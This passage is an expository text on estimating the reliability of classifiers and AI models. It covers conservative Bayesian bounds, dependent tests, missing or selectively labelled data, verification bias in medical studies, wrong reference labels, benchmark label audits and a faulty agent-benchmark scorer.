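A single error can reduce the confidence guaranteed by a conservative assessment to zero. Suppose an assessor's only belief is 90% confidence that the pmi is at most 10⁻⁵, and the test reveals an error. The least favourable prior given that error puts the whole 90% at a pmi of exactly zero. Errors are impossible at that value, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.

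To avoid this, the assessor must also state a lower limit for the pmi. For fatal events per mile, Zhao and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁵, since a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect. With the same limit in the example above, a single error would raise the requirement from 8,300 inputs to about 261,000. If the lower limit were 10⁻⁶ instead, the requirement would be about 54,000.

In this form, the method would be almost useless to the hospital. Suppose its tester is 90% sure that the pmi is at most 1%, is certain that it is at least 0.1%, and wants to claim that it is at most 2%. After ten errors in 1,000 scans, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is below 0.02%, even though the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval is 1.83%. The tester's beliefs are too vague to rule out the worst prior, which puts the whole 90% at a pmi of 0.1%, and that rate fits ten errors far worse than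 2% does.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor describe a belief in more detail by dividing the possible failure probabilities into several intervals and giving a probability to each. They then solve for the lowest probability, given that belief, that the next m inputs will produce no failures. They prove that after any failure at least three intervals are necessary, because with only two this lowest probability is zero.

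For comparison, Salako and Muhammad used a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values between 0 and 1. With this prior, 4,602 failure-free tests give a 99% probability that the next 46 inputs will all succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, and looked for the worst distribution within them. The requirement rose to between 39,294 and 46,861 tests, depending on the interval boundaries. The roughly tenfold difference comes from the shape of the uniform prior inside the intervals, for which an assessor may have no evidence.

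After one failure, the total rises to 9,229 tests with the uniform prior and to between 52,320 and 62,567 with the conservative priors. The 9,229 figure comes from a 1997 rule by Littlewood and Wright for software that developers repair during a test. The rule keeps the failure in the count and assumes the repair changed nothing. It is stricter than starting again, which would take at most 9,204 tests in total if the second attempt succeeded.

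If the middle interval in this example extends beyond a failure probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no amount of further testing can support the 99% claim after a single failure. Under the worst prior, the failure probability can stay at the top of that interval, and even an endless run of later successes cannot rule that value out.

### Sharing evidence between kinds of task

Language models make the problem of separate claims worse, because people use one model for many kinds of task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, group the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into subdomains. They assume that the success rates of the subdomains within a domain come from a common distribution, and they estimate its average and spread partly from the data.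 Results on basic Python exercises therefore also inform the estimate for data-science problems. The fewer labels a subdomain has, the more its estimate depends on results from the others in its domain. Results in one domain do not affect the estimates for another. They combine the estimates, weighted by the operational profile, into a figure for the whole model.

The method also uses imprecise probability, which replaces a single prior with a range of priors and reports the range of results. In the hospital example, suppose the tester's prior knowledge is worth 100 labelled scans and suggests a pmi between 0.5% and 2%. After one error in 100 labels, the average of the updated distribution lies between 0.75% and 1.5%, depending on the prior. After ten errors in 1,000 labels, it lies between 0.95% and 1.09%, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

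Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 on two coding and two reading benchmarks, and the mix of tasks made a large difference for one of them, GPT-4o. It answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. If nine-tenths of its reading tasks were of the easier kind, its success rate would be about 87%, and if nine-tenths were of the harder kind, about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same benchmarks, so its success rate would change by only about five percentage points. These mixes are hypothetical. For their main results, the researchers weighted the tasks by benchmark size because they had no records of real use.

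They define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. This probability falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. A model that succeeds on 87% of tasks has a 25% chance of completing ten in a row.

It is less clear whether the hierarchy saves labels. In a simulation with 1,900 tasks, a known success rate of 58.6% and the correct weights, a simple model that treated each subdomain separately gave a central estimate of 57.8%, while the new method gave central estimates from 57.4% to 58.2%. This range shows the influence of the prior but is not clearly closer to the true rate. The published results for a simulation ten times larger cannot all be right, because with the correct weights, the new method's central estimates (57.8% to 58.0%) lie entirely below its 90% interval (58.3% to 60.2%), although both should come from the same distributions.

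### Dependence between tests

All these calculations assume that the result of one test does not affect the chance of an error on the next. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a model that has two parameters, the overall failure probability and the probability of a failure right after a failure. When the second is larger than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so tests after the first would add no evidence.

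This extreme case matters even if an assessor thinks it unlikely. Salako and Zhao gave a 5% prior probability to clustering and another 5% to the opposite pattern, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulated, the guaranteed confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. Confidence falls because even a very reliable system with independent results is less likely to complete a longer run without failure, while a system that repeats its first result is just as likely to complete a long run as a short one. The doubt about alternating results made no noticeable difference.

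Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a test with some failures can give more confidence in the software than one with none. A few isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the results don't simply repeat one another. A long run without failures may mean that the test cases were too easy or that a faulty oracle missed the failures.

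A language model's answers can depend on each other through its memory of the conversation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues prevented this by starting each task in a fresh session. In a separate experiment, they asked one model 300 questions in a single session. To examine the effect of dependence, they then raised the assumed success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%. The estimates rose smoothly, but a higher success rate is not the same as clustered errors, so the experiment does not show how much less certain the estimates should be when errors cluster.

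At the hospital, the tester can remove the effect of arrival order by picking scans at random from the 100,000 in the operational dataset. The binomial interval then applies to the error rate in that dataset. The dataset itself may still be clustered, for example if all the scans come from one winter and two machines. Even labelling all 100,000 would then provide only limited evidence about next summer's patients or a third machine.

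## What happens when labels are missing for a reason

The calculations for random samples assume that the tester chose which cases to label. Many testers instead use labels that already exist because a doctor ordered a biopsy or a lender granted a loan. The reasons for those decisions may be related to whether the classifier was right. If they are, the reliability estimate is biased, and collecting more labels of this kind does not remove the bias.

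### Three kinds of missing labels

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let x be everything recorded about an input, including the model's output, and let y be the input's true label.

Labels are missing completely at random if every input has the same chance of lacking one, whatever x and y are. If a computer fault erases a random 40% of the hospital's labels, the model's error rate on the other scans is still 1% on average. The tester can discard the unlabelled scans, and the only drawback is a smaller sample.

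Labels are missing at random if the chance that a label is missing depends on x but, for a given x, not on y. Despite the name, the pattern can be very regular. Suppose doctors verify all 1,800 flagged scans and a random tenth of the unflagged ones. The tester then has 11,620 labels and finds about 910 errors, made up of 900 false alarms and ten of the 100 missed cases. Discarding the unlabelled scans gives a pmi of 7.8%, almost eight times the correct figure. It also overstates the model's sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that it flags. The true sensitivity is 90%, but the model flagged 900 of the 910 labelled diseased scans, or 98.9%.

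Inverse-probability weighting corrects both figures. The tester divides each labelled error by π(x), the chance that an input of that kind had of getting a label:

estimated pmi = (1/N) Σ errorᵢ / π(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the labelled inputs, N is the total number of inputs, and errorᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A flagged scan has π = 1 and counts once. A labelled unflagged scan has π = 0.1 and counts ten times, because it represents itself and nine unlabelled scans. The weighted total is 900 + 10 × 10 = 1,000 errors, which gives the correct pmi of 1% and sensitivity of 90%.

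Weighting works only if every kind of input has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable when human decisions determine which inputs get labels. For example, if every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the labelled data will contain no such defendants, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

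Labels are missing not at random if the chance that a label is missing depends on y even among inputs with the same x. Suppose the doctors again verify 9,820 unflagged scans, but choose patients who complain of pain, and nobody records the pain. These patients are more likely to be ill, so their scans might include 60 of the 100 missed cases. Weighting would then give 900 + 600 = 1,500 cases and a sensitivity of 60%. If patients with missed disease instead tend to move to another hospital, and only two of their scans are verified, the estimated sensitivity would be 98%. Neither discarding the unlabelled scans nor weighting the labelled ones gives the right answer, because the labelled scans do not represent the unlabelled ones.

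If the doctors had recorded the pain, the tester could include it in x, and the labels might be missing at random again. But *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) notes that it is difficult to tell whether labels are missing at random without access to the process that produced the data.

### Bounds that need no assumption

A tester can calculate the best and worst cases without assuming anything about the missing labels. Suppose a share m of the inputs have no label, and the known errors make up a share e of all inputs. The pmi is e if the model is right on every unlabelled input, and e + m if it is wrong on every one. Its accuracy therefore lies between 1 − e − m and 1 − e. This range has width m, so collecting more data does not narrow it if the same share of labels is missing.

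Now suppose the hospital's doctors follow up only the flagged scans, so that the tester gets 1,800 labels from their records and 98.2% of the scans have none. The pmi could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.1%. The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is exactly 50%, because every flag has a label. But the model found 900 cases and could have missed any number from 0 to 98,200, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.9% to 100%. A tester who used only the labelled scans would report a sensitivity of 100%, because none of the missed cases have labels.

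The tester can still use the 1,000 labels on unflagged scans picked at random. If exactly one of these scans is diseased, the exact 95% interval for the share of unflagged scans that are diseased runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. That means between about 2.5 and 546 missed cases, so the sensitivity lies between about 62% and 99.7%. The sample also has a 36% chance of containing no diseased scans, in which case the estimated sensitivity would be 100%.

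The same sample gives a fairly precise estimate of the pmi, between 0.90% and 1.45%. A hundred more missed cases would add only 0.1 percentage points to the pmi but reduce sensitivity from 90% to 82%.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers studied this problem long before deep learning. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy or another definitive examination after a positive test result, and the resulting error in the test's measured accuracy is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary heart disease.

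A standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that only the result of the test under study affects who gets verified. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that in this case sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative) need correction, but precision does not. If doctors also consider other information about the patient when choosing whom to verify, precision can be biased too.

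*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates a correction for verification bias with an invented study of 500 patients. The correction amounts to inverse-probability weighting with one weight for each test result.

| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among biopsied | Weight | Estimated diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
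| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 1.33 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, the test has a sensitivity of 91% (50/55) and a specificity of 58%. After correction, the sensitivity falls to 57% (67/117) and the specificity rises to 91%, so the test misses many people with the disease but correctly clears most healthy people.

This conclusion depends on the assumption about which patients get biopsies. If the 40 patients with normal images had biopsies because of symptoms, disease was probably less common among the other 360. Without any assumption about the patients who had no biopsy, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 12% to 94%.

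The corrected estimate can also change a lot by chance. Each diseased patient with a normal image counts ten times, so finding one such patient instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers mention a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

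Cronin and Vickers ran 2,000 simulations of a screening study with 5,000 people. They calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person gets a higher test value than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true AUC was 0.750. With disease status verified for 10% of the people, the corrected estimates averaged 0.758, so the method had little bias, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. With everyone verified, the range was only 0.728 to 0.774. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 77% of the simulations with 10% verified. When 60% of the people were verified but almost none of those verified had low test values, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

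Long follow-up can reveal cases that nobody verified at the time. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports how an AI system scored 1,254 breast cancers. The system gave its highest score to 92.7% of the 949 cancers that doctors had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers, which appeared later. Overall, it gave that score to 79.9% of the cancers. A tester without follow-up data would have reported 92.7%, about 13 percentage points too high.

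### Follow-up in the MASAI trial

The early results of the Swedish MASAI trial had the same gap. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI-supported screening and 5.0 in the group with ordinary double reading. Recalls in the AI group were also more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. Unlike these figures, an estimate of sensitivity required follow-up.

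Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (82 cancers) and 1.76 without (93 cancers). Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in interval cancers alone could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end was still low enough to meet the trial's main aim, which was to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

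Two years of follow-up may not reveal every missed cancer. Adding the two rates gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other group. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably because AI-supported screening found some tumours early, while similar tumours in the other group were still undiscovered after two years. The calculation treats women with these undiscovered tumours as healthy, which makes the 73.8% too high. However, some of these tumours might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them would not have helped the women.

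### Labels that depend on human decisions

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" for this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A judge may also notice things that are not in the file, such as the defendant's behaviour in court. If these affect both the decision and the outcome, the labels are missing not at random. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors makes evaluations misleading.

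Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the evaluator removes the ten riskiest. The court already knows how the remaining 80 behaved, so the evaluator can compare them with the strict judge's 80 without guessing outcomes. The comparison is fair only if both judges receive similar cases. Contraction also can't assess a model that would release people whom the lenient judge jailed.

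*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies bail decisions using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, among other strategies. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The second result requires releasing many people whom judges had jailed. No records exist of how those people would have behaved if released, so the result depends on assumptions about them.

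Bounds are an alternative to such assumptions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains bounds by Ben-Michael and colleagues with a loan example. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and an AI would accept 1,500 whom the loan officers refused. These applicants would lower the AI's error rate relative to the officers' by 15 percentage points if all of them would have repaid, and raise it by 15 points if none would have, which leaves a range of 30 points for the difference between the two error rates. Applicants whom both refuse do not affect the difference, because the AI and the officers are either both right or both wrong about them. Comparing the two therefore requires fewer labels than measuring the error rate of either.

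A randomised trial can give an exact comparison of loan officers working with and without AI advice, even though refused applicants have no labels. Random assignment gives both groups the same number of reliable borrowers on average. If the officers with AI advice accept 200 more of these borrowers, they must also refuse 200 fewer, so the unknown totals cancel out. The method assumes that repayment depends on whether a borrower got the loan, not on who made the decision. The trial measures officers who use AI advice, so it still gives only bounds for an AI deciding alone.

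*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about evaluating algorithms that might replace human decisions. If the humans used unrecorded information, the paper obtains only a range of possible results. To get exact results, it assumes that labels are missing at random given the recorded data and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

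### Filling in the missing labels

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. Dervovic and Cashmore propose a method called performance estimation by multiple imputation, which tries to show how plausible each value within the bounds is. It applies to classifiers with two classes and works as follows:

1. Give each unlabelled input a probability that its correct label is "diseased".
2. Draw a label for each of these inputs at random, using its probability, and keep all the known labels.
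3. Calculate the accuracy, sensitivity or other measure from the completed set.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, for example 100 times, and report the distribution of the results.

The probabilities come from the classifier's confidence scores, which Dervovic and Cashmore first calibrate on separate labelled data. They also developed a faster version that calculates a normal distribution directly instead of drawing labels.

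They tested both versions on six datasets, including census and credit records, and hid 10% to 30% of the test labels. The classifiers were sets of decision trees rather than deep networks. With 30% of the labels hidden completely at random, the accuracy estimate was off by about 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 when they discarded the unlabelled cases. But the error depended heavily on the probabilities they assigned to the missing labels. When they gave each one a 50% chance of being positive, the average error rose to 7.5 points. Using the overall share of positive labels gave 3.5 points, which was still much worse than discarding the unlabelled cases.

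In other tests, Dervovic and Cashmore chose which labels to hide based on the labels' values, so that between 10% and 90% of the hidden labels were positive. All the methods became less accurate. Imputation was still better than discarding for most measures, but discarding was better for sensitivity. When few of the hidden labels were positive, the calibrated probabilities for those cases were too high. Imputation therefore labelled some negative cases as positive, and the classifier appeared to have missed them, which made the estimated sensitivity too low.

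The probabilities must be calibrated for the unlabelled inputs. If labels are missing at random, the tester can calibrate on labelled inputs with the same recorded features, because disease is equally common among the unlabelled ones. This doesn't work if labels are missing not at random. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their method tolerates some random error in the probabilities, but only if they are correct on average.

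At the hospital, an error in the average predicted probability would be hard to notice. Suppose only the flagged scans have labels, and the model gives the unflagged scans an average disease probability of 0.1%. About 95% of the draws would then produce between 79 and 118 missed cases, which puts the sensitivity between 88% and 92%. If 0.5% of the unflagged scans were actually diseased, the model would have missed about 491 cases and its sensitivity would be 65%. The 88% to 92% range reflects only the randomness of the draws, not uncertainty about the 0.1%. To check that figure, the tester needs labels for unflagged scans, and 1,000 may not be enough. If one of the 1,000 were diseased, the 95% interval for the share of diseased scans would include both 0.1% and 0.5%.

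## What wrong reference labels do to the estimate

The corrections for missing labels assume that every recorded label is correct. If some reference labels are wrong, a test counts some correct answers as errors and some errors as correct answers. The effect on the estimated pmi depends on the label error rate, η, the share of reference labels that differ from the ground truth. It also depends on whether the model tends to be wrong on the same inputs as the labels.

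### Independent mistakes

Suppose there are two classes, the model's pmi is p, and a label is just as likely to be wrong when the model is right as when it is wrong. The test records an error whenever the model's answer differs from the label. With two classes, this happens when exactly one of them is wrong, because two wrong answers are the same answer. The model is wrong and the label right with probability p(1 − η), and the model is right and the label wrong with probability (1 − p)η. Therefore

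measured error rate = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = p + η(1 − 2p)

If 1% of the labels are wrong, a model with a pmi of 1% has a measured error rate of 1.98%, and a model with a pmi of 0.1% has a measured error rate of 1.098%. The second model makes a tenth as many errors as the first, but its measured rate is more than half as high. A larger test would reduce the random variation in these measured rates but would not bring them closer to the true ones.

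A tester who knows η can solve the equation for p, but the result is very sensitive to η. With a measured rate of 1.098%, p is 0.1% if η is 1% and 0.2% if η is 0.9%. To estimate η to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 38,000 labels against a better source.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a common version, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the input's true class. This assumption fails for blurred scans, on which radiologists and models are both more likely to miss a tumour.

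### Shared mistakes

Let s be the share of inputs on which the model and the label are both wrong. Each of these inputs drops out of the count twice, once as a model error and once as a label error, so the measured error rate is p + η − 2s. At the hospital, the model makes 1,000 errors on 100,000 scans. If 1,000 of the labels are wrong as well, the result depends on the overlap:

| Scans on which both are wrong | Measured errors | Measured error rate |
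|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2% |
| 10 (independent mistakes) | 1,980 | 1.98% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the labels hide every error. In the third row, the measured rate is correct only because 500 hidden errors cancel out 500 false ones. The tester cannot tell which row applies, because counting the mistakes that the classifier and the labels have in common requires the ground truth.

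The measured and true error rates can differ only because of inputs with wrong labels, so they are at most η apart, whatever the overlap and for any number of classes. If the measured rate is 1% and η is 1%, the pmi lies between 0% and 2%.

A good test result alone therefore cannot support a claim that the pmi is below η. Suppose the tester knows only that at most 1% of the labels are wrong. After 2,995 scans without a disagreement, the failure-free rule gives 95% confidence that the model disagrees with the labels on fewer than 0.1% of scans. But the bound on the pmi is 1.1%, and more scans cannot bring it below 1%. To claim a pmi below 0.1%, the tester needs a label error rate well below 0.1%. If that rate is at most 0.05%, the disagreement rate must also be below 0.05%, which takes 5,990 scans without a disagreement to show. Alternatively, the tester can assume that the mistakes are independent,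 but the claim then depends on that assumption and the estimate of η being correct.

### Wrong labels and rare classes

When disease is rare, wrong labels distort measured sensitivity far more than the measured pmi. Suppose 1% of the hospital's labels are wrong in each class, independently of the model. Ten of the 1,000 diseased scans then have the label "healthy", and 990 of the 99,000 healthy scans have the label "diseased". Half of the 1,980 scans with the label "diseased" are really healthy, and the model correctly leaves nearly all of those unflagged. It flags about 900 of the 1,980, so its measured sensitivity is about 45% instead of 90%.

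Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formula for independent mistakes:

loss of sensitivity = (share of healthy cases) × (share of healthy cases labelled diseased) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) / (share of all cases labelled diseased)

For the hospital, the loss in measured sensitivity is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.891 / 0.0198, or about 45 percentage points. The loss is zero only if the reference never labels a healthy case as diseased or the model is no better than chance. When the model and the reference tend to make the same mistakes, the measured sensitivity can instead be too high.

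Label errors matter for evaluations that use a language model to write the labels. The model reads radiologists' reports and records whether each mentions a disease, which is much cheaper than having experts label the images. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect of such errors on 10,000 artificial cases. They varied the share of diseased cases from 10% to 90%, and the labeller's sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%.

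In one setting, 10% of the cases were diseased and the diagnostic model was perfect. The labeller found every diseased case but also labelled 10% of the healthy ones "diseased". This produced 1,000 correct and 900 wrong "diseased" labels, so the perfect model's measured sensitivity was only 53%. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to a labeller with 95% specificity, which would give 69%.) With 30% of the cases diseased, the lowest measured sensitivity for a perfect model was 79%. With 90% diseased, measured specificity fell instead, to 53% if the labeller missed 10% of the diseased cases.

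Chavoshi and colleagues also tested a model whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 95%. When 10% of the cases were diseased and the labeller's specificity was below 95%, the measured sensitivity was too low, even if the model's and labeller's mistakes overlapped as much as possible. They recommend instructing the labelling model differently for rare and common diseases. For a rare disease, avoiding false "diseased" labels matters more than finding every case. A tester who also has some trusted labels can use them to correct the machine-made ones.

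### Audits of benchmark labels

Until about 2020, researchers studied wrong labels mainly in training data and often treated test labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They flagged examples on which a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label, and showed each one to five online workers. For the two largest datasets, they showed workers only a random sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

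On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the unflagged examples. In ImageNet's validation set, 2,916 of the 50,000 labels failed the check, but the workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of them. In the other cases, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers reached no majority.

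Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues explain that the mistakes are largely systematic, so a network can learn them. This is a problem for reliability estimates because, as the table of overlaps shows, a model that learns the labels' mistakes will get credit for repeating them.

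Benchmarks for language models have similar error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, contain errors. Its own audit of Arabic benchmarks removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%), with shares ranging from 0.6% in one cultural benchmark to 18.2% in a medical one. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), their version separates verified, revised and uncertain questions.

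The mistakes have several sources. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations whose original answers relied partly on GPT-4. In some cases, GPT-4 had apparently taken the wrong value from a patient's notes, such as haemoglobin instead of albumin. In others, the code for a medical score counted one value twice, or the question had no valid answer for that patient. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traced other mistakes to older datasets, which developers had copied into new benchmarks without checking.

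Land flagged suspicious labels using a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the models' abilities from their answers. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no clearly correct answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The 3% is as important as the 81% because most items in a benchmark are unflagged.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows how much an error count can depend on the judge. It audited the test part of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two AI answers, and flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs. One AI judge found 191 wrong labels among these. At least two of three judges agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Flagged pairs were mislabeled about 1.7 times as often as random ones. At that ratio, the flagged pairs, about 5% of the total, would contain only about 9% of the wrong labels.

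Automatic flagging also fails when labeling mistakes are common and consistent. A model trained on such labels learns the wrong convention and applies it with high confidence, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven annotators took about two years to audit a benchmark for sorting scanned documents.

### Faulty scoring code

When the oracle is a program, one fault can affect a large share of the results. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer and changes a database. The scoring code compares the final database with the result of a reference solution. To get that result, it resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version.

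The benchmark's own score avoids this fault because the code records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's test software scored each session again after it ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. Even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would pass the database check.

Chen tested four agents on 30 retail tasks, in 4,320 sessions. Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay changed 1,244 sessions from a pass to a failure and none from a failure to a pass. If the corrected results are right, the scoring code was wrong in 28.8% of sessions, each time recording a failure as a pass. The true failure rate would then be 34.5% instead of the measured 5.7%, the largest gap that a 28.8% label error rate allows.

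Correcting the fault also lowered the agents' success rates by 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points and changed their ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, behind Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max, whose scores were too close to rank one above the other. The corrected scores may still be slightly too high, because the code accepts a required number if it appears inside a longer one.

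### Two reference standards for the same X-rays

The choice of reference can also change the result of a study on whether AI helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did the task twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI that agreed with the public labels on 70% of the images. With those labels as the reference, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain.

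A panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the public labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in a grade too uncertain to count as healthy or diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not significant in the main analysis.

Most of this change came from leaving out the 23 uncertain images, since the gain on the remaining 27 was not significant with the public labels either. The effect of the labels themselves is clearer when all 50 images are kept. If the 23 uncertain images all count as healthy, or all as diseased, the gain is again not significant. The AI was trained on labels from the same public collection, and on the uncertain images it moved students' answers towards that collection's labels.

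Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the apparent benefit depends on which group of experts supplied the labels. They do not claim that the panel was right. Its three members often disagreed before they discussed the images, and their grades were more severe on average than those in the public collection.

### Bounds with an imperfect reference

A tester who knows how often the reference is wrong in each class can calculate the range of possible sensitivities without assuming independence. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the narrowest such range and applies it to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the manufacturer's study, 460 people with symptoms took both the rapid test and the reference, a PCR test.

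| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen positive | 99 | 5 |
| Antigen negative | 18 | 338 |

The antigen test missed 18 of the 117 people with a positive PCR test, a false negative rate of 15.4%. However, PCR tests miss infections too, for example when the swab picks up no virus. From earlier studies, Obradović assumes that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. The bounds then follow in three steps:

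1. The 117 positive PCR tests are 90% of the infections, so 130 people were infected and PCR missed 13 of them.
2. The antigen test found 99 of the 117 infections that PCR found. Of the other 13, it found between none and five, because only five people had a positive antigen test and a negative PCR test.
3. The antigen test therefore found between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections. Its sensitivity is between 76% and 80%, and its false negative rate between 20% and about 24%.

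The specificity also depends on how many of the same five people were infected. It is 100% if all five were, because the antigen test then gave no false positives, and 98.5% if none were. Sensitivity and specificity rise together, so the lowest sensitivity cannot occur with the highest specificity.

The reported rate of 15.4% lies outside the range. It would be correct if the two tests' mistakes were independent, but then the antigen test should have found about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed. It could have found at most five, because only five cases were positive on the antigen test and negative on PCR. Shared mistakes are plausible because both tests use swabs, usually from the same part of the nose or throat.

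If shared mistakes are likely, an extra assumption can narrow the range. Obradović assumes that when PCR misses an infection, the antigen test is at least as likely to miss it as to find it. This doesn't change the range in the manufacturer's study, but in a separate study of 877 people without symptoms, it narrows the range for sensitivity from 62–71% to 62–67%.

The bounds depend heavily on the reference's assumed accuracy. If PCR found only 80% of infections, the antigen test's sensitivity in the manufacturer's study would be between 68% and 71%. A tester who is unsure how accurate the reference is can calculate the bounds for every plausible accuracy and report the full range. The figures above leave out random sampling error, for which Obradović calculates separate confidence sets.

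The method can also show that a new test might be better than its reference. Suppose half of the people in a study have a positive reference result, the reference is right for 90% of both sick and healthy people, and the new test agrees with 90% of the reference's positive results and 90% of its negative results. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then each be anywhere from 80% to 100%. An ordinary comparison would give 90% for both and could never rank the new test above the reference.

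### What the FDA asks of reference labels

Obradović also describes the FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, which requires the reference standard to be the best available method but not a perfect one. Developers who use the reference standard may report sensitivity and specificity, while those who use another reference should report agreement with it.

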